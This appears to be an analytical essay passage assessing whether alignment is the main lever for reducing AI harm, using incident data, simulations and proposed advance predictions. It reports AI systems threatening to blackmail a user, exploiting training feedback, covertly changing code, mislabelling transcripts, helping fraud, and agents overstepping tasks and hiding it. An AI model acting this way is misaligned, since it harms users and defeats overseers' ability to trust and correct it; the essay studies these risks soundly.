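Defenders of the bottleneck claim can reply that past incidents came from weaker systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user, and says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow a loss of control. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback developers use to train them.

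*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found only weak evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns the wrong goal although its designers specified the right one. This may be because the problem isn't real, or because it affects only systems that pursue goals more than those of 2023 did. The agent break-ins of 2026 don't settle this, because the agents may have learned from flawed rewards in training, which the review treats as a separate problem called specification gaming. Whatever the cause, an agent with a broad goal and access to the real world can do damage without any agenda of its own, as Scientific American notes.

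Because real incidents are scarce, defenders also use simulations. Anthropic reported four kinds of alignment failure in simulated high-stakes work: agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Anthropic says these are not real-world incidents but calls them "early warning signs". Helping a user commit fraud would presumably count as misalignment only under the developer and affected-party readings, so the four failures don't all support the same version of the claim.

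Another reply is that the worst outcomes would not appear in incident records before they happened. Suppose recorded AI incidents kill 1,000 people a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned system kills all 8 billion of us. The expected toll from the catastrophe is 8 million deaths a year, so it hardly matters how a coder classifies the 1,000 recorded deaths. This is correct if the probability is right, but someone who worries about an engineered pandemic can do the same calculation. The argument is therefore a reason to give incident shares less weight in general, not to favour alignment over other work.

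Defenders can also argue that aligned systems would help with the other risks. The share averted leaves out most of this benefit, because the counterfactual changes only the system involved in the incident. In the Florida voice-clone fraud, an aligned assistant on the mother's phone might have warned her that the call was probably fake. The coder gives alignment no credit for this, since she had no such assistant.

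*Alignment is not all you need* objects that AI's help with concentrated power and lost incomes may come too late, because these problems arise when highly capable AI arrives, and earlier systems may not be good enough to solve them. The help also depends on who controls the AI. A would-be dictator who controls the most capable obedient system will not use it to restore elections.

### What alignment leaves untouched

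An aligned tool can serve a harmful user, as one did in the voice fraud. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". It also describes a "dangerous valley", in which more alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

For example, suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million and be worth $150 million to society as a whole. A serious accident would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would pay $200 million. The developer will release the system if the chance of an accident is below 50 percent, but society gains only if it is below 15 percent. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 60 to 30 percent therefore makes things worse, because the developer then releases the system. Further work that cuts the chance to 10 percent makes the release worthwhile for society.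 The valley exists because the developer doesn't pay for all the damage, so making developers liable for more of it would also shrink the valley.

Institutions can also do harm with systems that work as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of America's GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want, as is already the case in some states that live on oil revenue.

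Each AI in this story may do exactly what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also warn that remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer need employers, but they rely heavily on a state that no longer depends on them.

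A model aligned with everyone's interests probably would not prevent harm to democracy that builds up as many firms replace workers with AI. Suppose a firm replaces forty bookkeepers with an AI that keeps accurate accounts. That decision has almost no effect on democracy, and the AI could avoid even that effect only by refusing ordinary bookkeeping. A coder who applied the but-for test to each firm would find almost no harm, even if a million such decisions together did a lot of harm.

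This argument is also a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Incident records contain few structural cases, so a defender of alignment could fairly ask why a lack of past examples should count against one forecast and not the other.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with the capabilities of models, and that the way people design, test, deploy and govern a system matters more. If so, the reply that past incidents came from weaker systems is less convincing, because more capable models would not necessarily bring a different mix of harm. But Hoffmann argues from examples of simple systems that did harm, such as shift schedulers and gunshot detectors, and doesn't calculate a correlation. Simple systems could dominate the record just because far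 more of them have been in use, and for longer. To measure risk, one would need to know how often people used each kind of system without incident.

### The share and the value of further work

Even a correct share would not tell a funder what to pay for next. The share measures what perfect alignment would achieve, whereas a funder can buy only a small step towards it. Roughly:

value of extra work = harm at stake × share averted × fraction of the remaining gap that the work closes

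Suppose 1,000 units of harm are at stake, and that perfect alignment would avert 10 percent of it and perfect human review 40 percent. Another year of work would close 1 percent of the gap to perfect alignment but only 0.1 percent of the gap to perfect review, because many people already work on review. A funder would then avert 1 unit of harm by spending the year on alignment and 0.4 units by spending it on review, even though review's share is four times as large. If the year of alignment work closed less than 0.4 percent of its gap, review would be the better choice.

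Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a case of this kind without using any incident share. He counted about 7 researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400 people, and saw very little research anywhere with a plan for solving the core difficulties within five years. The count is now old, and it is ambiguous evidence because a field can be small when outsiders overlook it or when nobody knows how to make progress. Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could not find enough good ones. If so, training researchers would have helped more than funding positions.

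Experts disagree about how tractable alignment is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, since companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. On either view, the most useful next step could be to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, even if alignment is the bottleneck.

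The value of extra work also depends on what developers will do anyway. A company that sells a coding agent loses customers if the agent ignores instructions, so it has a commercial reason to align the agent with its users. It has less reason to protect people who will never be its customers. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends that public-interest institutions focus on alignment that reduces large-scale risks. A charity could therefore find that alignment with users would prevent a fair amount of harm and still have good reason to leave that work to companies.

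In 2022, Peter4444 asked for work that compared misuse, misalignment and incompetence by both risk and tractability. Rohin Shah replied that this mostly hadn't been done, and pointed to one survey in which experts disagreed widely. Incident coding can help compare the risks, but it doesn't measure tractability.

### Predictions to make in advance

Each side can explain almost any share after seeing it. If the share is low, defenders can say the dangerous systems have not arrived yet, and if it is high, critics can say coders blamed the model for what its operators did. Both sides would learn more if they agreed on the incidents, coding rules and thresholds before seeing the results.

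The most useful prediction concerns autonomy. Both sides could agree to code every incident from 2027 and 2028 that involves an AI agent, and to record whether a person approved the agent's steps or the agent worked alone for hours. Those who expect alignment to decide future harm should predict a larger misalignment share in incidents where the agent worked alone, perhaps 30 percent compared with 10 percent. With 50 incidents in each group, that would be 15 cases against 5, which is unlikely to be chance, whereas 8 against 5 could easily be. Comparing incidents from the same two years also reduces the effect of changes in press coverage.

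If the misalignment share is no higher among the agents that worked alone, this counts against the defenders, unless developers trained those agents more carefully. In that case, a low share would be a success for alignment research. One could check by running older and newer models on the same tasks, as Anthropic did after its incidents. If the older models did much more harm at similar levels of skill, better alignment reduced the harm.

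METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* could supply another series. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how far it went to hide this. In 25 incidents, the agent did both. Defenders might predict that the scores will rise as agents become more capable. But because METR includes only apparent misalignment, its list can't show whether misaligned behaviour causes a growing share of all harm, only whether that behaviour is getting worse.

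The share of incidents that MIT labels intentional rose through 2025, which supports critics who worry mainly about harmful users. These critics should predict that misuse will keep growing as models follow instructions better. If misuse instead shrinks because models refuse more harmful requests, that is evidence for alignment under the developer or affected-party reading.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could test their forecast, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI spends without supervision. The last two would rise with any wide use of AI, so a rise alone would be weak support for the forecast. A stronger test is their prediction that people will lose influence even where the systems do as they are told.

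| Who makes the prediction | Prediction | Result that would count against them | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who think alignment will decide future harm | Misalignment causes a larger share of incidents when agents work alone | The share is no larger than when a person approves each step | Developers aligned the autonomous agents better |
| People who expect aligned AI to reduce other risks | Bank customers with an AI assistant that screens calls lose less money to fraud | They lose as much as similar customers without one | Fraudsters target the customers who have the assistant |
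| People who worry about harmful users | Misuse causes a growing share of incidents as models follow instructions better | The share falls as models refuse more requests | Newspapers lose interest in deepfakes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence as AI takes over work, even if each system does as its operator asks | Labour's share of income and citizens' influence hold steady after AI takes over much of the work | Governments acted in time to prevent the loss |
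| Hoffmann | The setting affects harm per use more than the model's capability does | In the same setting, more capable models do much more harm per use | People give the more capable models riskier tasks |
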